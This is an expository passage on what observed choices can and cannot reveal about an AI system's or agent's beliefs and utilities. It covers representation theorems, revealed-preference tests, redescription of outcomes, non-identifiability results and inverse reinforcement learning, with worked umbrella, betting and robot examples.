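Limits on what a policy may observe can also make good policies hard to find. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) trained small decision trees to move around a four-cell grid. The trees choose actions through a series of yes-or-no tests and can use only the results of tests since the last move. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best deterministic policy for such an agent may not maximize the value of every observation at once,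 and that a randomizing policy can do better.

In their experiments, Q-learning, a value-based method, found the best tree in only 3% of runs, but found the best policy 50% of the time when the policy could use the full state. Q-learning updates the value of one observation at a time, but changing the action for one observation can change what the others indicate about the hidden state, and therefore their values. In a classification task where hidden information didn't cause this problem, Q-learning consistently found the best tree.

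## What axioms and observed choices can establish

The examples so far started from a known training score, but someone who uses an AI system that another company built usually sees only its choices. Economists have the same problem with shoppers and investors, and one of their main tools is the representation theorem. Such a theorem states that a set of choices satisfies certain conditions, called axioms, if and only if some objective of a given form would produce those choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing AI systems this way, because one can check the axioms against a system's answers without knowing which answers are right.

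### Preferences over every option

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944. Their options are lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. The observer must know how the agent ranks any two lotteries. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
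- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Preferences between lotteries also determine the sizes of the utilities. In the umbrella problem, suppose a dry day without the umbrella has a utility of 100 and rain without it has a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between rain with the umbrella for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a dry day without it and a 30% chance of rain without it, then rain with the umbrella has a utility of 70. The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any preference.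 As Buchak explains in *Decision Theory*, the utilities are otherwise unique.

In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities are known. His options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. He showed that if preferences between acts satisfy seven axioms, they determine a utility function, with the same freedom as before, and a unique probability for every event. Bets reveal the probabilities, an idea Buchak traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry must think rain is more likely than not.

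A unique probability is exactly what an observer of a trained policy would like to have, but obtaining it takes a huge number of comparisons. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) notes that an agent can normally choose from only a small part of the acts that Savage's theory covers. With two states and four outcomes, the umbrella problem has 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable acts, which make 120 pairs. The person only ever chooses between two of these acts, taking the umbrella and leaving it. One of the other 14 would get them soaked when it is dry and give them a dry day when it rains. (Savage's axioms actually require infinitely many states, so the full list of acts is infinite.)

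A policy shows only one choice per situation, and in the umbrella problem all three choices are between the same two acts. An observer could ask a language model about the other pairs, and Andrews points out that such questions are easy to generate in large numbers. But when the policy answers a hypothetical question, it is acting in a different situation, a conversation about umbrellas. Its answer is evidence about what the system would do with a real umbrella only if one description covers both situations.

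### A finite record of choices

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem works with whatever choices the observer has, recorded as a list of purchases and the prices at the time. Suppose an AI agent orders tea and coffee for an office and spends $9 each week.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Order | Cost of the other week's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 1 coffee | $6 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 tea, 4 coffee | $6 |

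In week 1 the agent could have bought the week 2 order and spent the remaining $3 on more of both goods. If more is always better, it must value the week 1 order above the week 2 order. In week 2 the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking, so no utility function that increases with the amounts fits both orders. The assumption that more is better is needed because a constant utility function fits every data set, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

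Longer cycles cause the same problem. One order is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of such comparisons that leads from an order back to itself and includes a case where the rejected order was strictly cheaper. An agent that maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that if the data satisfy GARP, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them.

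The proof constructs the function. It looks for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each week t such that, for every pair of weeks,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of order s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t)

The utility of any other order is then the smallest value the right-hand side takes across the weeks when the new order replaces s. For the table, the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. If the agent had instead ordered 5 tea and 2 coffee in week 2, also for $9, that order would have cost $12 in week 1, and the first condition would be u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁. Both conditions would then hold with u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and also with u₁ = 0, u₂ = 2, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/2. Afriat's theorem needs much less data than the older theorems, but it also establishes less, because the utility function isn't unique and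 includes no beliefs.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito added beliefs in 2015. In their setting, which Andrews also proposes for testing AI systems, an agent buys tickets that pay a fixed sum in one state of the world. Suppose rain tickets cost twice as much as dry-weather tickets, and the agent buys 2 rain tickets and 1 dry-weather ticket. A risk-averse agent would do this only if it thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later the prices are reversed, the agent has more money, and it buys 9 rain tickets and 10 dry-weather tickets. Now it must think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the larger purchase the first time, but no single belief fits both. Echenique and Saito's axiom excludes all contradictions of this kind, and any finite data set that satisfies it fits some belief and some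 concave utility function.

Andrews stresses that a system can pass every one of these tests with a terrible belief and a terrible utility function.

### Known utility, unknown beliefs

An observer who knows the training utilities can check whether any belief about the state would make an action maximize expected utility. Suppose there are two states and three actions. Action A has utility 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, B has utility 0 in the first and 3 in the second, and C has utility 1 in both. If q is the probability of the first state, A has expected utility 3q and B has 3(1 − q). At least one of these is 1.5 or more for every q, so no belief makes C the best action.

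We can reach the same conclusion without mentioning beliefs. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B pays 1.5 on average in each state, which beats C in both. Neither A nor B alone does this, because A does worse than C in the second state and B does worse than C in the first. If C paid 2 in each state, no mixture would beat it in both, and C would be best for any q from 1/3 to 2/3.

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, call the general result the Wald–Pearce lemma, after Abraham Wald's work in 1949 and David Pearce's in 1984. An action is best for some belief exactly when no mixture of actions does strictly better in every state. One direction is easy: a mixture that is better in every state is better on average under any belief. For the other direction, imagine a game in which nature picks a belief and the agent picks an alternative to the action in question.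 The agent wants the alternative's expected advantage to be large, and nature wants it to be small. By von Neumann's minimax theorem,

min_q max_α E_q[u(α) − u(a)] = max_α min_q E_q[u(α) − u(a)]

where a is the action and α is a mixture. If no belief justifies a, the left-hand side is positive. The right-hand side is then positive too, so there is one mixture that beats a under every belief, including certainty about each state. In the example with C paying 1, both sides equal 0.5. The best nature can do is choose q = 1/2, and the best the agent can do is toss a coin.

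The lemma depends on knowing the utilities. If the payoffs are dollars and the agent's utility is the square root of the amount, the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.87 in each state, and C, which pays a certain dollar, is best for beliefs between about 0.42 and 0.58. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion can only add to the choices that some belief would justify.

Wald's complete class theorem applies similar reasoning to whole policies. In a finite problem, a policy is optimal for some prior if no other policy, including randomized ones, does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the umbrella problem, for example, the forecaster's error rates are known, but the prior chance of rain can be anything.

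| Forecasts on which the person takes the umbrella | Average utility on wet days | Average utility on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy only | 17.5 | 84 |
| Rainy only | 42 | 92 |
| Cloudy and rainy | 59.5 | 76 |

"Cloudy only" does worse than "rainy only" on both wet and dry days, so it isn't optimal whatever the chance of rain. "Cloudy and rainy", the policy produced when training stopped too early, is optimal if the prior chance of rain is between about 48% and 84%, well above the true 30%. With the training utilities, this policy can therefore be described as maximizing expected utility only if the agent has a distorted belief.

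### Choices that look foolish afterwards

Information that arrives between decisions makes it harder to show that a sequence of choices did not maximize expected utility. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest 1 in a project, then either invest another 1 or pull back. A completed project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Investing and then pulling back loses 1 whatever the conditions, while never investing loses nothing. But the executive may have received good news before the first decision and bad news before the second. Replacing "invest, then pull back" with "don't invest" would require knowing at the start that bad news was coming.

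De Oliveira and Lamba therefore consider only deviation rules that the agent could follow, where a change to today's action can depend on past actions but not future ones. They prove that no combination of prior and information flow justifies a sequence of actions exactly when some such rule improves that sequence in every state and makes no other sequence worse in any state. In the executive's case, a rule against the first investment would also prevent the successful projects, so it fails the test.

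A record of many similar decisions can still reveal a mistake. Executives who pull back lose 1 and those who continue gain at most 2, so the first investment is worthwhile on average only if at most two-thirds of them pull back. If three-quarters pull back, no information could have made all their choices optimal. The same calculation would apply to an AI agent that often abandons tasks halfway, provided the observer knows the agent's gains and losses and the agent's actions don't affect what it learns.

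### Utility that depends only on where things end

A toy coherence theorem allows any utility function that depends only on the final state. It assumes that the agent always knows the current state and that each action has only one possible result. Under these conditions, some policies maximize utility only if every final state has the same value.

Suppose a robot can move from any room to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in the kitchen it ends in the kitchen, though it could have gone to the hall, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. When it starts in the hall it ends there, so the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so all the rooms must be equally good.

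For longer tasks, one works backwards, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the robot can still reach from it. If the policy moves to state X when Y was available in one episode, and to Y when X was available at the same time step in another, then X and Y must have equal values. The final states that the policy reaches from them must also have equal values. If such equalities link all the final states, only a uniform utility fits the policy exactly. Otherwise, one can group the final states that must be equal, rank the groups by the remaining choices, and use the ranks as utilities. Similarly, if a nearly optimal agent makes contradictory choices between two states, their values must be close.

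The test requires utility to depend only on the final state. If moving lowers utility, the stationary robot may be maximizing utility by staying put, and if any step along the way can be rewarded, every policy is optimal for some reward function. The test also requires the robot's choices from many starting points. An observer who only sees it start in the kitchen and stay there learns only that the kitchen is at least as good as the other rooms, which is consistent with many utility functions. The argument also fails if the robot can't see which room it is in, because the value of a room then no longer determines what the robot should do.

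### Preferences over interventions

The beliefs in Savage's theory are probabilities of states, and they don't describe what causes what. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derive a causal model from preferences. In their theory the world consists of variables, and equations determine some of them from the others. An action sets one or more variables to chosen values, sometimes only if a condition holds, as in "if the soil is dry, open the valve".

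If an agent that controls a greenhouse is indifferent between opening the valve and opening the valve while also wetting the soil by some other means, it behaves as if opening the valve already wets the soil. Halpern and Piermont infer each causal judgement from an indifference of this form. Their five axioms require, among other things, that setting a variable to the value it already has makes no difference, and that causes don't run in a circle. Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they rank actions by expected utility under some causal model, some probabilities for the outside factors, and some utility function.

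The agent might also be indifferent because it doesn't care about the soil. In that case it would be just as indifferent to opening the valve while keeping the soil dry, and its preferences wouldn't show what it thinks the valve does. Halpern and Piermont prove that the causal model is unique exactly when, for every intervention and every other variable, only one value of that variable leaves the agent indifferent. (This applies to circumstances that the agent considers possible.)

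These preferences would again be hard to observe, because the agent has to rank interventions that no one can carry out in isolation, such as making the soil wet without changing anything else. The theorem also covers only single decisions, while most trained agents make many in a row.

### Rescuing expected utility by redescribing outcomes

When choices violate the axioms, one can always ask whether the observer has described the outcomes correctly. Buchak discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, prefers staying home to Rome because Rome bores him, and prefers mountaineering to staying home because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences run in a circle. But if staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone to Rome, the circle disappears.

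The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous case. The table gives the prize, in millions of francs, for each ball that might be drawn from an urn of 100. It follows Baccelli and Mongin's *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021).

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
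| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function for money allows both choices. A has higher expected utility than B exactly when 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), which is also exactly when C has higher expected utility than D. The usual way to reconcile the two choices with expected utility is to relabel B's outcome on ball 11 as "0 with regret", since the agent gave up a certain fortune. If 0 with regret is bad enough, A and D both maximize expected utility.

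The objection to redescribing outcomes this way is that it can make any choices count as consistent. Buchak argues that if an outcome includes the alternative the agent rejected, no outcome appears in more than one choice the agent could actually face, so its choices can't contradict each other. The theorist has to invent the remaining preferences, such as whether Maurice would rather stay home having turned down Rome or stay home having turned down mountaineering. No one could ever offer him that choice, and the beliefs and desires attributed to him depend on which preferences the theorist invents. Knowing what he prefers in one context also reveals nothing about what he prefers in a slightly different one. In the extreme case, a trivial utility function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does.

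Philosophers have proposed limits on when to treat two outcomes as different. Broome would distinguish them only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, James Dreier only if the agent actually has a preference, and Philip Pettit only if they differ in a property that the agent cares about. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects limits based on rationality, because an agent can irrationally prefer one of two outcomes that it ought to value equally. His objection seems right for describing trained systems, since training can produce irrational preferences.

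In Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory, an agent's attitude to risk affects how much weight it gives to its worse outcomes. Richard Pettigrew (2015) defends redescription in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, arguing that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that hers can. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that it can't.

Baccelli and Mongin test the rescue by working out the idea of regret more fully. An agent that chooses A and draws one of the first ten balls should also feel regret, because it missed 500. If we calculate regret ball by ball, A compares with B exactly as C compares with D, since balls 12–100 cause no regret in either pair. An agent that picks A to minimize its largest possible regret therefore picks C as well. An agent that dislikes disappointment enough does choose A and D, because B pays 139 on average and D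 pays 50, so getting nothing is more disappointing with B. But the value of ball 11 then depends on what the other balls would have paid, which violates the axiom the redescription was supposed to save. Baccelli and Mongin are more favourable to a redescription of the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets with unknown odds, because that redescription refines the states as well as the outcomes and connects with an established theory.

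A redescription is useful for predicting an AI system if it also applies to choices the observer hasn't seen. A theory of disappointment does this because it assigns a value to every outcome of a new gamble. Writing "with regret" in one cell of a table accounts for the old choices but doesn't predict new ones.

### Whether the represented beliefs are real

A system whose choices satisfy every axiom may still lack the beliefs that a representation theorem assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the actions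 that keep her safe. The theorem depends only on preferences, so it assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

One could reply that Holmes's condition is impossible, because having a belief partly consists in acting on it. Buchak describes a functionalist view of this kind, on which utilities are psychologically real but partly defined by their role in preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that beliefs are also connected to emotion, perception and memory, and there is no reason to define them by preference alone. People can also fail to act on what they believe, as when someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless leaves the room to avoid touching one.

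The lookup table for the umbrella problem makes the same choices as a program that calculates the chance of rain. Any theorem that starts from choices therefore assigns the same beliefs to both, even though only the program contains a number for the chance of rain that an engineer could find and change.

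## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from utilities

A program's beliefs are difficult to infer from its choices alone, even if it maximizes expected utility perfectly, because its probabilities and utilities affect its choices only through the products P(s) × U(s, a), summed over the states.

Pick any positive factor c(s) for each state. Multiply the state's probability by the factor and divide the utilities in that state by it:

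P′(s) = c(s) P(s) / Z and U′(s, a) = U(s, a) / c(s)

Z is the sum of c(s)P(s) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Every action's expected utility is its old value divided by Z, so the best action stays the same.

In the umbrella problem, it rains on 30% of days, and taking the umbrella gains 70 on a wet day and loses 80 on a dry one. Suppose the factor is 3.5 for rain and 1 for dry weather. The probabilities become 1.05/1.75 = 60% and 0.7/1.75 = 40%, and the gain on a wet day falls to 70/3.5 = 20. A person with these beliefs and utilities takes the umbrella only if they think the chance of rain is above 80%. They think this only after a rainy forecast, when they put the chance at 90%, so they behave exactly like the person with accurate beliefs.

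More forecasts don't help distinguish the two descriptions, because each forecast multiplies the odds of rain by the same amount under both. The descriptions predict different choices only if something replaces the person's belief instead of updating it, as the fully trusted instrument did earlier. If that instrument reports 60%, the person with accurate beliefs takes the umbrella. The other person leaves it if they adopt the 60% figure, but takes it if they combine the reading with their own prior, which raises their estimate of the chance of rain to 84%.

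Abram Demski gives an extreme case in *Policy Alignment*. An agent that values only love may seem to ignore evidence that love isn't real. We can say that it considers a loveless world almost impossible, or that it doesn't care what happens in one.

### Prizes that are worth the same everywhere

Savage's theorem derives a unique probability from preferences, so it seems to show that behaviour can separate beliefs from utilities. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) describes Savage's test for comparing two events. The agent chooses between two gambles. One gives the better of two prizes in the first event and the worse in the second, and the other swaps the prizes. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, the events are equally likely.

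An agent's choice between bets on two events shows which event it considers more likely only if the prizes matter equally to it in both. Savage's axioms require a better prize to be better in every state, but they don't ensure that it is better by the same amount in every state. The theorem gets a unique probability by assuming that the amount is the same.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how much the probabilities inferred from an agent's choices depend on which prizes are assumed to be equally valuable in every state. Their example used bets on the exchange rate between the dollar and the yen. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen, and an agent is indifferent between winning $1 in the first case and winning $1 in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable in both cases, the agent thinks the cases are equally likely.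 But the same two bets pay 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If a yen is equally valuable in both cases, indifference means that 100p = 150(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability for the first case, so p is 60%. Both analyses satisfy Savage's axioms, and we can't tell from the agent's choices which currency to treat as having constant value.

Savage's theory also requires the umbrella owner to imagine getting soaked on a dry day, and it assumes that this is exactly as bad as getting soaked on a wet day.

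### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Savage's theory requires preferences between gambles that may be causally impossible, such as Broome's example of a bet that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids such gambles by having the agent rank propositions, roughly by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

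This theory leaves more freedom than Savage's. Let V(A) be the utility of proposition A, on a scale where a proposition that is certain to be true has utility 0. Bolker proved that the agent's preferences stay the same if we replace its probabilities and utilities with

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = aV(A) / (1 + cV(A))

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps 1 + cV(A) above zero for every proposition. In Savage's theory c is always 0, so only the scale of the utilities can change.

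Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* describes an agent that takes a left or right path without knowing which of two worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right to a pleasant village. The table shows the change for a = 1 and c = −1/2.

| World and path | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
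|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

Under the new description, the agent is more pessimistic but has more to gain. Going left is still better, with a utility of 0.29 against −0.22 for going right, compared with 0.25 and −0.25 under the old description. But the agent now believes its path is evidence about the world. It gives Left World a probability of 29% if it goes left and 67% if it goes right, rather than 50% either way.

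That is a strange belief if nothing connects the path to the world, and an observer could reject the description for that reason. But rejecting it assumes that the agent understands its environment, which is what the observer was trying to find out. Demski acknowledges that Savage's axioms exclude the change but considers this "cheating".

Broome describes one exception, in which the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 then makes 1 + cV(A) negative for some proposition A, so the probabilities are unique. This rarely helps with trained systems, because the total reward is bounded in a task with bounded rewards and a fixed length.

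### A gambler with two descriptions

Some redescriptions fit only the choices they came from. Suppose an agent has $100 and can bet on an event that has a 0.6 chance of happening. Its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. At even odds, staking a fraction f of its money has an expected utility, apart from a constant, of

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

Suppose an agent with $100 and logarithmic utility can bet at even odds with a 0.6 chance of winning. Its expected utility is highest when it stakes a fraction f = 0.2 of its money, or $20, which leaves it with $120 or $80. An extra dollar is then worth 1/120 if it wins and 1/80 if it loses. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.6/120 and 0.4/80, which are both 0.005. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average winnings, would also weigh an extra dollar equally in the two outcomes if it thought the chance of winning was 0.5.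 It would then be indifferent between all stakes at even odds, so it could also stake $20.

If the bet instead pays 2 to 1, the logarithmic agent stakes $40 and ends up with $180 or $60. The risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.5 expects to gain 50 cents on every dollar, so it stakes everything. To fit a stake of $40, we have to lower its belief to 1/3, because the logarithmic agent's products of probability and marginal utility are now 0.6/180 for a win and 0.4/60 for a loss, and the second is twice the first.

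Traders call such numbers risk-neutral probabilities and, as *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out, often use them to price financial products because this simplifies the mathematics. But in this example they depend only on the odds. An agent with logarithmic utility that thought the chance of winning was 0.7 would stake $40 at even odds, and the matching risk-neutral belief would still be 0.5, so that belief doesn't even distinguish a small bet from a large one.

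A different description works at all odds. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of winning is 0.5, but the logarithm of its wealth matters 1.5 times as much to it if the event happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.75 and 0.5, which are in the same ratio as 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent stakes $20 at even odds and $40 at 2 to 1. No bet on this event can distinguish it from the original agent, because the factor of 1.5 depends only on whether the event happens, not on the odds.

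A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* shows how changing only part of the calculation can lead to a mistake. A founder has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but prefers to think of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both have an expected value of $0.9 billion. The founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed. The true chance rises to 18%, and the expected value to $1.64 billion, but the founder's 90% rises only to 95%, and the expected value to $0.95 billion. If a buyer offers $1.2 billion, the founder sells when keeping the company would be better. To avoid this, the founder would also have to change how much the buyer's money is worth in the case where the startup would have failed.

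### Goals and the procedure that pursues them

These examples all assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. People make systematic mistakes, so someone who wants to learn their goals must also learn how they turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this procedure a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce the person's policy.

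Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever the reward. In chess, for example, the same games fit a player who wants to win and picks good moves, and a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst moves for losing. Observing more games doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

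The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They describe three pairs that are nearly as short as any:

- a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, with a reward that is always zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does;
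- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does.

Any compatible pair of planner and reward already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. A few extra instructions then turn the policy into any of the three pairs. A few instructions also reverse both the planner and the reward, so the person's true goals and their exact opposites are almost equally simple. Penalizing programs that take a long time to run doesn't remove the problem either.

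Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these three. Such an explanation has to record which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions.

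Critics have replied that the reasonable explanation could be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people act by planning for goals, the shortest program for their policy may contain those goals and that planner, and the three odd pairs would then be slightly longer. Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists every event, yet physicists still trust simplicity.

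The first reply weakens the conjecture, but it is less effective against the reversed goals, because their programs differ by only a few instructions and the choice of programming language can determine which is shorter. The comparison with physics is also limited. Two theories that predict every experiment equally well are equally useful to a physicist, but a machine meant to help someone will do opposite things depending on whether that person wants to win or lose.

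Requiring the agent to maximize expected utility rules out the chess player who picks the worst moves, but false beliefs can also make an agent act against its own goals. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. Her utilities in these two explanations are exact opposites, but calling is the best action in both, given her beliefs.

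The umbrella owner could also be someone whose utilities are all reversed, so that they want to get wet, and who takes each forecast to mean its opposite. If this person believes the chance of rain is 92% after a sunny forecast, 65% after a cloudy one and 28% after a rainy one, they take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. We can exclude this description by requiring the person to know the forecaster's real error rates. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative when they concern what a person wants or what counts as rational, and they argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's goals. Reading Alice's thoughts could also settle the matter, but only for someone who already knew which thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

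### Estimating beliefs and utilities together

*Policy Alignment* suggests that a helpful machine may not need to separate beliefs from utilities. It could learn only the products of probability and utility, and do what its owner would want given the owner's own beliefs. A commenter objects that a machine that has the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner thinks tickets are a waste of money. Demski replies that the owner would approve if they considered the machine reliable about lotteries, and otherwise has good reason not to want the ticket. The products are enough as long as everyone relies on the owner's beliefs. Predicting what the owner would do after learning the numbers requires knowing how the owner's beliefs would change.

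With some assumptions, choices can reveal beliefs and utilities together. Return to the gambler, and assume that the value of an extra dollar is 1/wealth^γ, where γ measures caution: 0 for a risk-neutral agent and 1 for a logarithmic one. Assume also that γ is the same whether the agent wins or loses. If p is its belief, the stake of $20 at even odds implies

(120/80)^γ = p/(1 − p)

One bet isn't enough, because every γ has a matching belief. An agent with γ = 2 and a belief of 69% would stake $20 as well. But the stake of $40 at 2 to 1 implies

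(180/60)^γ = 2p/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2^γ = 2, so γ is 1 and p is 0.6. The more cautious agent would have staked only $27 on the second bet. We can recover both values because we assume that money matters equally whether or not the event happens. If we allow an unknown factor like the 1.5 above, the two bets determine only the product of that factor and the odds p/(1 − p).

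Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, do something similar for long sequences of actions. To explain why animals often do worse than they could, they assume that an animal acts optimally under its own, possibly wrong, model of the world. A list of numbers, θ, describes the animal's rewards, how it thinks its movements work and how noisy its senses are. The researchers know the real environment but not θ, and they can't see what the animal perceives or believes.

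They first train a single neural network to act well for every θ in a chosen range, by giving it θ as an input and drawing a new one for each episode. Then they look for the θ that best explains the recorded actions. Since they don't know what the animal saw, they generate 50 possible sequences of observations, work out the beliefs b each would produce, and adjust θ to increase

Σ_l Σ_t [ log O(o_t | s_t; θ) + log π(a_t | b_t; θ) ]

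where l numbers the sequences and t the time steps. The first term measures how likely the imagined observations are in the real states, and the second how likely the recorded actions are given the resulting beliefs. The method repeats these steps with the improved θ.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a neuroscience task in which a "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground and the agent must steer to where it was, getting a reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground. Using data from 500 fireflies, with about 5 to 15 recorded steps each, the method recovered values close to the true θ of simulated agents.

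Besides assuming that the agent acts rationally given its own beliefs and rewards, the researchers choose the form of the rewards and of the agent's model in advance, which rules out arbitrary factors like c(s). They also approximate the agent's uncertainty with a bell curve, and report that a more flexible approximation showed this to be reasonable for the firefly task. The simulated agents satisfied these assumptions by design. For an animal or a trained network that didn't, the method would still return the best-fitting θ, even if no θ could describe the agent's real beliefs and rewards.

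## Inferring the utility when the world model is known

Kwon and colleagues had to estimate an animal's beliefs and its rewards together. The problem is simpler if the observer knows how the environment works and can assume the agent knows it too, because only the rewards are left to estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function from the environment's dynamics and a policy, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy from the dynamics and a reward function. Researchers use it to study what animals want, and to train machines on tasks such as driving that are easier to demonstrate than to score.

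### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list R with one number per state. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, with one row for each current state, and let P_π be the same matrix when it follows policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

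(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and the product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected discounted reward from each state onwards under π. Multiplying it by P_a gives the average value of the states that action a leads to. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead to states with an average value at least as high as any other action gives, which is Bellman's equation with the reward as the unknown.

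Suppose a farm robot is always in either the barn or the field. At each step it can stay or cross to the other place, and its discount factor is 0.5. If its policy is to cross to the field and stay there, the condition reduces to R(field) ≥ R(barn). The reward in the field could be slightly higher than in the barn, a million times higher, or the same.

A constant reward satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment. If every state has reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't matter where an action leads and the left-hand side is zero. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, since an agent that is indifferent to everything might do anything. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives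 by a wide margin, and to penalize large rewards. Amin and Singh regard any such rule as a heuristic.

Adding a constant to a reward function can change which behavior is optimal, though. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, treats the change as harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. A robot that can end its shift early will stop at once if every step has a reward of −1 and keep going if every step has a reward of 1.

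### What a noisy policy leaves open

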